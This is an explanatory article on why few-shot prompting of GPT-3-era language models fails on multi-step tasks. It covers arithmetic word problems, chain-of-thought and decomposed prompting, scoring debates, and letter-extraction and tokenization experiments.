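# Why few-shot prompting fails on complex tasks: composition and multi-hop reasoning in GPT-3-era language models

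## How few-shot prompting works and what makes a task composite

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to do a task by placing a few worked examples, called demonstrations, in the text that the model continues. The model gets no further training. The method became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and over the next two years researchers tried it on tasks ranging from translation to arithmetic. It did well on many one-step tasks but often failed on tasks that chain several steps, even when the same model could do each step alone.

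### How GPT-3 continues a text

A language model takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any input. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text, most of it from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

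A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer word breaks into several. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word. Each token enters the model as one item from a fixed vocabulary, so the input does not directly include the token's letters.

The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 turns every token into a list of 12,288 numbers and sends these lists through 96 layers in sequence. Each layer first adds information from earlier positions in the text to each position's list, then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, ending in one new token. The model uses the same 96 layers for each token regardless of how hard the question is.

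To write more than one token, the model repeats the process. In symbols, a forward pass computes

p(wₙ | w₁ w₂ … wₙ₋₁),

the probability of the next token wₙ given all the tokens so far. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* describes OpenAI's service in just these terms: the program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until it reaches some limit.

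That 2021 paper also describes a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks each token. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The demonstrations are only text that the model conditions on, and they have no effect once the prompt is gone. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning and contrast it with fine-tuning, which updates the weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of one task. They distinguish zero-shot prompts, which contain an instruction and no demonstrations, from one-shot and few-shot prompts. Their few-shot prompts contained as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. They left open whether a model learns a new task this way or recognizes one from its training.

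### One task, two prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a toy task that shows the main prompt formats well. The model has to take the last letter of each word in a name and join the letters, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". An answer-only prompt for this task could read:

```text
Join the last letters of the words in "Lady Gaga". The answer is ya.
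Join the last letters of the words in "Alan Turing". The answer is ng.
Join the last letters of the words in "Amy Brown". The answer is
```

The prompt ends where the answer should start. If the model has picked up the pattern, "yn" is the most likely continuation. Wei and colleagues call this standard prompting. The demonstrations contain only inputs and final answers, so a reader has to work out how each input leads to its answer.

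A chain-of-thought prompt spells that out:

```text
Join the last letters of the words in "Lady Gaga". "Lady" ends in y.
"Gaga" ends in a. Together these make ya. The answer is ya.
```

"Alan" ends in n and "Turing" ends in g, so joining the last letters of the two words gives ng.

Join the last letters of the words in "Amy Brown".
```

With a chain-of-thought prompt, the most likely continuation is a pair of short sentences about "Amy" and "Brown", followed by the answer. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. Each sentence becomes input to later forward passes, so the letters y and n are already in the text when the model has to produce "yn". With an answer-only prompt, the model has to work out the letters during the forward passes that produce the answer.

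Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) express the difference in notation in *Decomposed Prompting*. The model draws an answer A from p(A | Q, D, θ), where Q is the question, D the set of demonstrations and θ the weights. In an answer-only prompt, each demonstration is a pair (Qⱼ, Aⱼ). A chain-of-thought prompt keeps the same Q and θ but adds written steps T to each demonstration, which becomes (Qⱼ, (Tⱼ,₁, …, Tⱼ,ₖ), Aⱼ).

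Two other formats break a task into smaller parts. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model lists easier subproblems and then solves them in order, reusing earlier answers. In decomposed prompting (Khot and colleagues), one prompt splits the task into sub-tasks, and each sub-task goes to a separate prompt or program with its own demonstrations.

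Writing out reasoning steps uses tokens, and GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 at a time, roughly 1,400 English words. The demonstrations, the question and the model's output all had to fit within that limit, which affected how researchers designed their experiments. When Wei and colleagues drew demonstrations from a collection of school math problems, they took only examples of 60 tokens or fewer. Zhou and colleagues wrote repeated actions in a shorthand borrowed from Python. Khot and colleagues cut down a question-answering dataset until at least four chain-of-thought demonstrations would fit.

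### Tasks made of other tasks

A task is composite when its answer has the form g(f(x)), where step f works on the input x and step g works on the output of f. In the name task, x is "Amy Brown", f picks out the last letters y and n, and g then joins them into "yn".

Factual questions can have the same structure. Khot and colleagues use the example of asking in what country Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, was manufactured. The function f goes from the roller coaster to its maker, Mack Rides, and g goes from the maker to its country, Germany. Mack Rides does not appear in the question, so the model has to supply it. Arithmetic fits the pattern more loosely. In 6 + (4 × 8), a kind of problem that Brown and colleagues included in their tests, f multiplies to get 32 and g adds 6. Here g needs the 6 from the original question as well as the output of f, but it still has to wait for f.

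A chain can have more than two steps. Wei and colleagues also used a puzzle in which a coin starts heads up and each person in a series either flips it or leaves it alone. Each person acts on the state the previous one left, so every extra person adds a step.

How finely to divide a task is partly a choice. Picking the last letters of "Amy Brown" can be treated as one step or as two: separating the name into words, then finding the last letter of each. Khot and colleagues write a solution as a sequence ((f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)), in which the function fᵢ answers the sub-question Qᵢ with Aᵢ, and the last answer Aₖ is the answer to the whole task. Their definition allows finer divisions because any of these functions may contain a further sequence. The claim that a model can do every step but not the whole task therefore depends on how the task is divided. To support it, an experimenter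 has to test the steps in that division separately, on the same inputs that come up in the full task.

### Three ways a task gets harder

A single step may be hard. Suppose the name task asks for the third letter of each word instead of the last. The length of the names and the outline of the procedure stay the same, but finding each letter now takes some counting.

A question can also require more steps. "What is the capital of the country that Lost Gravity comes from?" is hardly longer than the original question. Answering the new question takes three lookups instead of two, though the extra fact, that Berlin is the capital of Germany, is an easy one.

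The input may also be longer while the operations stay the same. A ten-word name requires the same letter-picking and joining as a two-word name. Irrelevant facts mixed in with the ones a question needs can also lengthen the input without adding steps to the solution. Khot and colleagues used a dataset of this kind, with invented people, films and awards and many distracting facts.

Each of these can fail on its own. A model might pick letters reliably from short names but not from long ones. It might join any list of letters correctly but miscount when finding the third letter of a word, or retrieve two facts separately but fail to use the first to find the second. These failures need different fixes. More demonstrations of letter-picking address a hard step, but there is no obvious reason they should help with a chain of lookups.

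Experiments do not always keep the three apart. In the name task, a longer name also means more letters to pick. Wei and colleagues showed the model two-word names, tested it on names of three and four words, and described the harder cases both as longer inputs and as problems with more steps. Success on inputs longer than those in the demonstrations is usually called length generalization. For math word problems, Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of steps in the solution. When accuracy falls on "harder" problems, readers therefore need to check what the experimenters increased.

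### The models behind the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from five models.

| Model | Maker and date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, or davinci | OpenAI, May 2020 | The original model, trained to predict text |
| davinci-001, presumably text-davinci-001 | OpenAI, around January 2022 | GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions |
| code-davinci-002 | OpenAI, March 2022 | A successor trained on text and program code |
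| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI, March 2022 | code-davinci-002 with further training to follow instructions |
| PaLM 540B | Google, April 2022 | A separate model with 540 billion parameters |

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 to different base models, despite their similar names. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by fine-tuning the original davinci on answers that people had written and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. It made text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of public source code. The two text models therefore differ in both their underlying model and their instruction training. Ye and colleagues place both 002 models in a later series, GPT-3.5, although many papers from 2022 call them GPT-3.

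The dates for OpenAI's later models are those of public announcements. OpenAI made instruction-trained models the default on its service on January 27, 2022, after more than a year of trial use (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). It then announced text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 as its latest versions. A forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, dates that announcement to March 15.

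The later models also had room for more demonstrations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) lists a limit of 2,048 tokens for davinci and 4,000 for both 002 models. It lists the sizes of the 002 models as unknown. OpenAI set January 4, 2024 as the date for replacing davinci, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002.

### What a person would do with the same examples

Brown and colleagues began from the observation that people can usually take on a new language task after a brief instruction or a few examples. Zhou and colleagues added that people can solve problems harder than any they have seen before. Both groups state these claims as common knowledge and don't measure them, but the claims are hard to dispute for tasks as small as joining letters.

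The answer-only prompt that Zhou and colleagues used for their version of the letter task contains no instruction. It pairs the list "think, machine" with "ke" and the list "think, machine, learning" with "keg". Most readers will need a moment to notice that each output joins the last letters of the words. They have then worked out both f and g from two examples and can apply them to lists of any length, though longer lists take more time.

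Language models of 2020 to 2022 often failed to do this, but a different prompt could get the same model to carry out the steps one by one, with no change to its weights.

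## How accuracy falls as steps are added

In 2020, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without an error but failed almost four in five problems that combined two operations on one-digit numbers. Some loss is unavoidable because each added step is another chance for error. One-step scores make that loss easy to calculate, but on several tests from the period accuracy fell much further.

### GPT-3's arithmetic scores

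Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests with 2,000 random problems in each. Most of the problems were worded as questions, such as "What is 48 plus 76?". The prompt contained 50 demonstrations, and only exactly correct answers counted.

| Task | GPT-3 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
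| Four-digit addition | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 21.3% |

GPT-3 had probably not memorized the answers to the three-digit arithmetic problems. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it could not show how many similar problems were in the training text.

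The last row of the table is the closest to a pure test of composition. Each problem has three one-digit numbers and two operations, with brackets around the last two numbers, as in 9*(7+5). The program that generated the problems picked each operation at random from addition, subtraction and multiplication. GPT-3 scored 21.3%, and its weakness at multiplication (29.2% on two-digit products) cannot fully explain the low score. If the two picks were independent, four problems in nine, or 44%, contained no multiplication. These problems needed only additions and subtractions of small numbers, which GPT-3 got right at least 98.9% of the time when tested on one operation at a time. Solving all of these problems and no others would have given a score of 44%, so GPT-3 must have missed more than half of them.

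Two differences between the tests call for caution. Some of the combined problems have a negative number inside the brackets, as in 6+(3-8), and the two-digit tests never used negative numbers as inputs. Without those problems, 34% of the test remains, which is still well above GPT-3's score. The combined problems also used symbols and brackets where the two-digit tests used words, which may have lowered accuracy.

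### Word problems with one operation and with two

For a second comparison, Wei and colleagues tested a later model, text-davinci-002, on several collections of school math word problems. The problems in one collection, SingleOp, take one operation. Those in another, MultiArith, take two. Roy and Roth (2016) collected the 600 MultiArith problems from a website of school worksheets for *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*. They chose 100 problems for each of six types, such as addition followed by subtraction, or subtraction and division. None of the problems contains irrelevant numbers. A typical problem asks for the total number of books on 3 shelves of mysteries and 5 shelves of picture books, with 9 books on each shelf, which is (3 + 5) × 9 = 72.

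GSM8K, the hardest of the three, has 8,500 grade-school problems. The arithmetic is elementary, but according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a solver often has to pick out the relevant quantities, see how they depend on one another and carry out a sequence of calculations.

| Test | Answer-only prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one operation) | 90.9% | 88.8% |
| MultiArith (two operations) | 33.8% | 91.7% |
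| GSM8K (longer problems) | 15.6% | 46.9% |

The same eight problems served as demonstrations throughout, and some took more than one step. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so finding his total takes a multiplication and an addition. The answer-only prompt therefore showed the model two-operation problems with their correct answers.

SingleOp and MultiArith are two of the four parts of the MAWPS benchmark, and papers often give only the benchmark's average. With an answer-only prompt, text-davinci-002 scored above 80% on three of the parts and 33.8% on MultiArith. Its average of 72.7% hides this gap and makes the model look moderately skilled at word problems in general.

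### What independent errors would predict

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and an error at one step makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely. A problem with n steps then comes out right with probability

pⁿ.

With p = 0.909, the SingleOp score, ordinary slips would reduce accuracy on two-step problems to 0.909² = 0.826, or about 83%. Actual accuracy on MultiArith, whose problems have two steps, was 33.8%. At 90.9% per step, accuracy would fall that low only after about eleven steps. The GSM8K score of 15.6% would correspond to between nineteen and twenty steps, far more than a grade-school problem requires.

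The model must have been much less reliable at the steps inside MultiArith problems than at SingleOp problems. If it had got each of two steps right on 90.9% of problems, it would have failed each step on 9.1%. Even if the two kinds of failure never fell on the same problem, only 18.2% of problems would have gone wrong, and the score would have been 81.8% rather than 33.8%. The assumption of independence therefore can't explain the mismatch.

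That could happen in two ways. The steps in MultiArith may be harder. Two numbers and one operation allow only six calculations, counting both orders for subtraction and division, while three numbers allow dozens. The wording may also be trickier. Or the steps may be no harder, and the model may have been unable to do both before writing anything down.

The chain-of-thought scores favor the second explanation. When its demonstrations included written steps, the same model solved 91.7% of the same MultiArith problems, so it could choose the right operations and carry them out. The pattern also holds across models. In the table below, the second column is the SingleOp score, and the third is that score squared.

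| Model | One operation, answer-only | Predicted for two | MultiArith, answer-only | MultiArith, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 68B | 36.5% | 13.3% | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2% | 53.6% | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| PaLM 8B | 41.8% | 17.5% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9% | 77.3% | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1% | 88.5% | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 33.8% | 91.7% |
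| code-davinci-002 | 93.1% | 86.7% | 44.0% | 96.2% |

When prompted to write out their steps, six of the seven models scored within ten points of the prediction, and the seventh, LaMDA 68B, from an earlier family of Google models, exceeded it by 19. With answer-only prompts, every model fell short, most by 40 points or more. The starkest case was PaLM 62B, which solved 87.9% of one-operation problems but only 7.3% of two-operation problems. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 73.7% of the two-operation problems.

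So these models could do each step, but answering immediately kept them from combining the two. The gain could come from seeing the procedure spelled out or from having the first result already written down, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

On GSM8K, by contrast, text-davinci-002 still failed more than half the problems when it wrote out its steps. Arithmetic errors caused few of these failures. When Wei and colleagues had a program redo the calculations in the model's written steps, the score rose only from 46.9% to 49.6%. They also read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA 137B and judged that 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. The rest were nearly right, with a calculation error, a mixed-up quantity or one missing step. Low GSM8K scores therefore reflect trouble with both composition and understanding the question, so MultiArith is better evidence about composition.

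### More demonstrations and larger models

In 2022, the two standard remedies for a weak few-shot result were to add demonstrations or use a bigger model. Neither helped much on multi-step problems with answer-only prompts.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) gives scores for text-davinci-002 with different numbers of question-and-answer demonstrations. On MultiArith, the model scored 17.7% with none, 33.7% with two and 33.8% with eight. On GSM8K, it scored 10.4%, 15.6% and 15.6%. Nearly all the gain came from the first two demonstrations. Wei and colleagues went from 8 to 16 demonstrations in preliminary experiments and report that answer-only prompts still did not match chain of thought, though they give no figures.

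Extra demonstrations did help on some tasks, such as four-digit addition, where GPT-3's accuracy rose from 4.0% with no demonstrations to 14.0% with one and 25.5% with 50. But an addition question already names the operation. In a word problem, the model has to work out which operations to use, and an answer such as 72 gives little sign of which ones produced it.

Larger models did better with answer-only prompts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Wei and colleagues describe the scaling curves for these prompts, which plot accuracy against the number of parameters, as flat on many reasoning tasks. PaLM's scores on GSM8K were 4.9% at 8 billion parameters, 9.6% at 62 billion and 17.9% at 540 billion, a gain of 13 points for a model 67 times as large. With chain-of-thought prompts, which include written reasoning steps, the same three models scored 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9%. The written steps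 did not help the smallest model, so a model needs a certain level of skill before the method works.

Increasing LaMDA's size improved its accuracy far more on one-step problems than on two-step problems. Between its smallest version, at 420 million parameters, and its largest, at 137 billion, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 73.2% on SingleOp, whose problems take one operation. On MultiArith, whose problems take two, accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 7.6% when the model answered directly.

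Accuracy did rise at the top of the size range, however. PaLM went from 7.3% to 42.2% on MultiArith between 62 and 540 billion parameters. OpenAI's models also improved, from 4.5% for text-curie-001 to 33.8% for text-davinci-002, which also had a newer base model, so that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Does the scoring create the failure?

All these tests give full marks for an exact answer and none for a near miss. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such scoring can make steady progress look like a long failure followed by sudden success. They were challenging the claim that large models acquire "emergent abilities", skills that are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly at some size.

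Their argument starts from an answer of L tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). Let p rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, for an answer of five tokens. Accuracy climbs from 3% to 59%, with most of the rise near the end. The average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line from 2.5 to 0.5. A researcher who looks only at accuracy sees a jump, although the underlying skill never jumped.

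Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two demonstrations. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, the improvement with model size was smooth. With more test problems, even the small models had accuracy slightly above chance. They acknowledge that errors are not really independent, and they do not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

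*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that accuracy scores can hide gradual improvement. On three tasks, smaller models' error rate stayed near 100% even as the probability they gave to the correct answer kept rising. That probability also began to rise faster at the model size where accuracy jumped, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the change.

GPT-3's addition scores help show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from all-or-nothing scoring, because longer sums have longer answers. A score of 80.2% on three-digit sums implies that the model got each digit right about 93% of the time. At that rate, all-or-nothing scoring would have reduced accuracy to about 75% on four-digit sums and 69% on five-digit sums. The actual scores were 25.5% and 9 to 10%, which imply per-digit rates of about 71% and 62%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains a little of the fall,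 but most of it came from GPT-3 getting individual digits wrong more often as the sums grew. Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy fell at roughly the predicted rate as answers lengthened, but they compared answers of different lengths within one kind of sum, whereas in the tests by Brown and colleagues the numbers being added also grew.

Digits are an imperfect unit for counting steps, because a long number may be split into tokens that don't match the columns of a sum. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a model's arithmetic depended on how its numbers were split, and notes that Meta's Llama 3 always splits them into groups of up to three digits. This splitting may have caused some of GPT-3's trouble with numbers longer than three digits.

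The scoring objection is much weaker for word problems. The answer to a MultiArith problem is usually a small whole number like 72, hardly longer than the answer to a one-operation problem, and the same rule scores both, so answer length cannot explain the drop from 90.9% to 33.8%. A model that answers directly must get both hidden operations right to earn any credit, but the p² calculation already accounts for this and predicts 83%.

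The objection does hold for the smallest models. Between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, OpenAI's models improved from 3.2% to 13.5% on SingleOp. Squaring those scores predicts a rise from 0.1% to 1.8% on two-operation problems, which is too small to notice among 600 problems when some correct answers are lucky guesses. A flat curve in that range therefore doesn't show that the models had stopped improving. Between PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B, the predicted score rises from 17.5% to 77.3%, which is large enough to notice, but the actual score rose only from 4.2% to 7.3%.

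Partial credit is also a flawed measure of arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 counts as a single-token slip but is wrong by 7,000. Researchers still disagree about the wider claim, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

### Where current models stand

The scores from 2020 and 2022 are out of date. Leading models now solve nearly all of GSM8K and MultiArith when they write out their steps, so the two tests no longer distinguish between them. Researchers studying composition have had to build new tests. Some of these also fix a weakness in the comparison above, which took its one-step and two-step scores from different sets of problems.

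*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joined pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first became an unknown number, X, in the second. If a model scores S₁ on the first questions alone and S₂ on the second, it should score S₁ × S₂ on the pairs if its errors are independent. The paper defines the reasoning gap as the actual score minus this expected score. Cheaper models that had done about as well as expensive ones on ordinary GSM8K dropped significantly on the pairs. By the same formula, text-davinci-002 had a gap of −49 points between SingleOp and MultiArith in 2022.

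Models still show such gaps on harder mathematics. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) divided problems into intermediate milestones and looked for composition gaps, where a model solves the milestones but not the full problem. It found them in 33 to 48% of problem families, depending on the model, or 24 to 37% after excluding cases where the grading had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. The researchers confirmed 18 families by hand as real failures of composition. When they gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, an outline of the solution and the correct answer to every milestone, it solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts.

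## Letter extraction: a step that demonstrations of the whole task do not teach

When asked to restore reversed words, such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects", GPT-3 got only 0.44% right, even with 100 demonstrations in the prompt. The arithmetic word problems of 2022 combined steps that models could do one at a time. Failures on letter puzzles are harder to interpret, because a model that reads text as tokens may have trouble even identifying the letters.

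### GPT-3's word puzzles

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 five kinds of word puzzle. For each kind, they took the 10,000 most frequent English words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted them in a particular way, and had the model restore the originals.

| Distortion | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols or spaces between the letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
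| All but the first two and last two letters scrambled | opoepnnt | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters cycled round | lyinevitab | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| All but the first and last letters scrambled | criroptuon | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
| Word reversed | stcejbo | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

Going from one demonstration to 100 helped with every puzzle except reversal. GPT-3 did best on the words with symbols between the letters, probably because the symbols made each letter its own token, already in the right order. The tokenizer splits a backwards word into whatever short chunks its vocabulary contains.

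Awkward chunks can't fully explain the failure on reversed words, because GPT-3 solved 15.1% of even the harder anagrams, and scrambled words break up in much the same way. Restoring a scrambled word also takes a search through possible orders, while reversal follows a fixed rule. The model may have guessed scrambled words from familiar fragments, since the anagrams keep their outer letters in place and "lyinevitab" keeps nearly the whole word intact. A reversed word offers few such fragments, so the model would have to find the letters and then write them from last to first.

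### Why first letters were easier than last letters

The input doesn't include a token's letters, so the model has to learn from its training text that "Simon" ends in n. Some of that knowledge may be stored in the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model first converts it to.

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) trained small classifiers to predict a token's letters from its embedding alone, using four open models of roughly 7 billion parameters. For three of the models, the classifiers got the first letter right more than 80% of the time but did worse on later letters. The models recovered the rest of the spelling in the layers after the embedding. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, the letters became much easier to detect a little under halfway through the layers.

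The same models can spell well when they write a word's letters in order. LLaMA3-8B spelled out 94.41% of tokens letter by letter without a mistake. Hiraoka and Inui contrast this with earlier findings that models often fail to name the letter at a given position. One likely reason is that a model spelling a word in order can build on the letters it has already written, while a model naming the last letter directly must find it without writing the earlier ones.

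Results in the 2022 paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" fit this account. Asked to join the first letters of the words in a name, GPT-3 got nine of ten common names right without writing any steps. Joining last letters was much harder. On two-word names with answer-only prompts, PaLM scored 2.6% at 8 billion parameters, 6.8% at 62 billion and 7.6% at 540 billion. When it wrote out the steps, it scored about 18%, 85% and 99%.

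If errors on the two letters were independent, a score of 7.6% would mean that PaLM 540B got each letter right about 28% of the time, since 0.28² is roughly 0.08. With written steps, its per-letter accuracy was above 99%. The model could therefore find the last letter of a common name, but it usually failed when it had to find two letters and join them before writing anything. The researchers did not report how often it could name a single last letter without written steps, so the scores don't show whether it failed at finding the letters or at joining them.

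The model also had to write down the letters before answering, or the explanation in the demonstrations did not help. LaMDA 137B scored 5.8% with answer-only prompts and 77.5% with a chain of thought before the answer. When the demonstrations gave the same explanation after the answer, it scored 0.0%.

### The k-th letter experiment

First and last letters are at the edge of a word, but Khot and colleagues set a harder version of the task that could ask for the letter at any position. One of their demonstrations takes the fourth letter of each word in "Herbert Alexander Simon" and joins the letters with spaces to give "b x o". They had found that text-davinci-002 struggled to pick out the k-th letter of a single string. The task therefore contains a step that the model could not do reliably even on its own, unlike the additions and multiplications in word problems.

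Each prompt for the whole task contained three demonstrations on strings of three words. One asked for the first letters, one for the fourth and one for the last. The test questions asked for the third letters, which no demonstration covered. The test strings had three, four or five words, and some questions called for semicolons instead of spaces. Each test set had 100 questions, and the researchers averaged the scores over three versions of every prompt, each with different demonstrations.

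Every method in the comparison had the model write out steps, so the experiment tests which steps to write and where. An ordinary chain of thought goes from the word "Herbert" to the letter at position 4, b, in a single step, while decomposed prompting uses two.

It begins with a main prompt, the decomposer, whose demonstrations show only which sub-question comes next and which specialist prompt should answer it. The model writes the first sub-question. The controller, an ordinary program, sends it to the right prompt and adds the answer to the decomposer's text. The model then writes the next sub-question. For position 3 of "Herbert Alexander Simon", the steps are as follows.

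| Specialist prompt | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Split | What are the words in the string? | Herbert, Alexander, Simon |
| Split | What are the letters of "Herbert", with their positions? | (H, 1), (e, 2), (r, 3), (b, 4), (e, 5), (r, 6), (t, 7) |
| Pick | What is at position 3 in that list? | r |
| Split, then pick | The same two questions for "Alexander" | e |
| Split, then pick | The same two questions for "Simon" | m |
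| Merge | Join r, e and m with spaces | r e m |

A further prompt, between the decomposer and the specialists, turns "the letter at position 3 of Herbert" into the two smaller questions about splitting and picking. A three-word string takes about 20 calls to the model, including those that only write sub-questions. The input to the call that picks the third item from the list contains neither the original question nor the other words.

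Decomposed prompting scored close to 100% at all three lengths. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts scored lower with each of the three sets of demonstrations, and the chain-of-thought scores fell noticeably as the strings grew longer. In *Code Prompting*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in chain of thought on the plain last-letter task, using lists of 4 to 12 words.

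### The same procedure in a single prompt

Khot and colleagues tested whether decomposed prompting did better only because it gave the model a better procedure. They wrote the same procedure into ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations, which listed the words, wrote out the numbered letters of each one, picked the letter at the right position and joined the results. The model then had to do every step in one continuous text. They also gave least-to-most prompting the same detailed steps. Both methods still did worse than decomposed prompting, which used separate prompts.

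Every demonstration in the single prompt spelled out the procedure, so a missing procedure can't explain that result. The errors are also evidence against that explanation. In one, the model numbered the letters of "Sheila" correctly, with e at position 3 and i at position 4, but then wrote that the letter at position 3 was i. Decomposed prompting produced the same kind of error less often. With "Nancy", for example, the model numbered the letters correctly but picked c instead of n.

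In all four letter-extraction errors that Khot and colleagues print, the model gave the fourth letter instead of the third. The demonstrations covered position 4 but not position 3, so the model may have copied a position it had just seen. It may also have counted one letter too far, and four errors are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Khot and colleagues argue that separate prompts teach a hard sub-task better because each can hold a broader set of examples. In the set of prompts they print in full, the split prompt has four demonstrations, the pick prompt has six, the merge prompt has five, and the prompt that links splitting to picking has three. The whole-task prompt has only three.

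That comparison makes the difference look larger than it was. The three whole-task demonstrations cover nine words in total, so the detailed chain of thought contains nine numbered lists and nine picks, while the pick prompt contains six picks. The single prompt therefore did not lack worked steps, but the specialist prompts had more variety. The pick prompt includes examples of selecting words as well as letters, and the merge prompt includes examples with commas, with spaces and with no separator.

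The specialist prompts were also much less cluttered. When the model reaches the last word of a five-word string in the single prompt, the text before it contains 14 numbered lists, nine from the demonstrations and five of its own, and it has to pick from the right one. The pick prompt contains seven. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and clutter. Separating them would take specialist prompts containing only the steps that already appear in the whole-task demonstrations.

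In the main version, the controller loops over the words automatically, which could have explained the result by preventing the model from skipping one. When the researchers had the model write a sub-question for each word itself, the scores were exactly the same, which ruled out this explanation.

### Spelling or composition?

These failures may be due more to tokenization than to the difficulty of multi-step tasks. A model that can't tell which letters a word contains will fail to join or reverse them, however well it combines steps. One way to check is to make the individual letters visible to the model.

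In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, on each task with ordinary text and again with the characters separated in both the input and the output. In the separated version, "rewols" became "r-e-w-o-l-s" and the answer "slower" became "s-l-o-w-e-r".

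| Task | Ordinary text | Characters separated |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 46.4% | 75.8% |
| Unscrambling a word | 50.8% | 16.2% |
| Correcting a misspelled word | 78.8% | 64.0% |
| Converting units by moving a decimal point | 84.2% | 56.2% |

Separating the letters with hyphens cut the reversal failure rate from 53.6% to 24.2%, so difficulty identifying the letters probably accounted for more than half of the failures. The true share may be larger, because the hyphenated text was longer and only 25 demonstrations fit instead of 50. But the model still got the order wrong in about a quarter of cases, even with the letters separated.

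Hyphens can also hurt performance. A model can unscramble or correct a word more easily if it recognizes the word, and hyphens make familiar words look strange. Unit conversion got worse too, even though it requires only moving a decimal point, not recognizing words. Huang and colleagues suggest that separating characters makes GPT-3's earlier training less useful. Some of the remaining reversal errors may therefore come from the odd format.

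Further evidence for the spelling explanation comes from T5-small, a much smaller model that Huang and colleagues trained on 20,000 reversal examples. With ordinary tokens, it reversed 49.3% of strings whose tokens had appeared in those examples and 0.25% of strings with new tokens. When it read and wrote single characters, it scored 99.8% and 97.3%. With ordinary tokens, the model had apparently learned to reverse each token separately, without learning a general rule for letters.

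However, access to a word's letters is not enough for a model to reverse it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about each token's letters to its embedding. Accuracy rose by 14.8% on counting letters and by 5.9% on tasks about their positions. On 100 reversal questions, accuracy stayed at 0%, and the models usually wrote the word forwards. T5-small could use the letters, probably because it had practiced reversal thousands of times.

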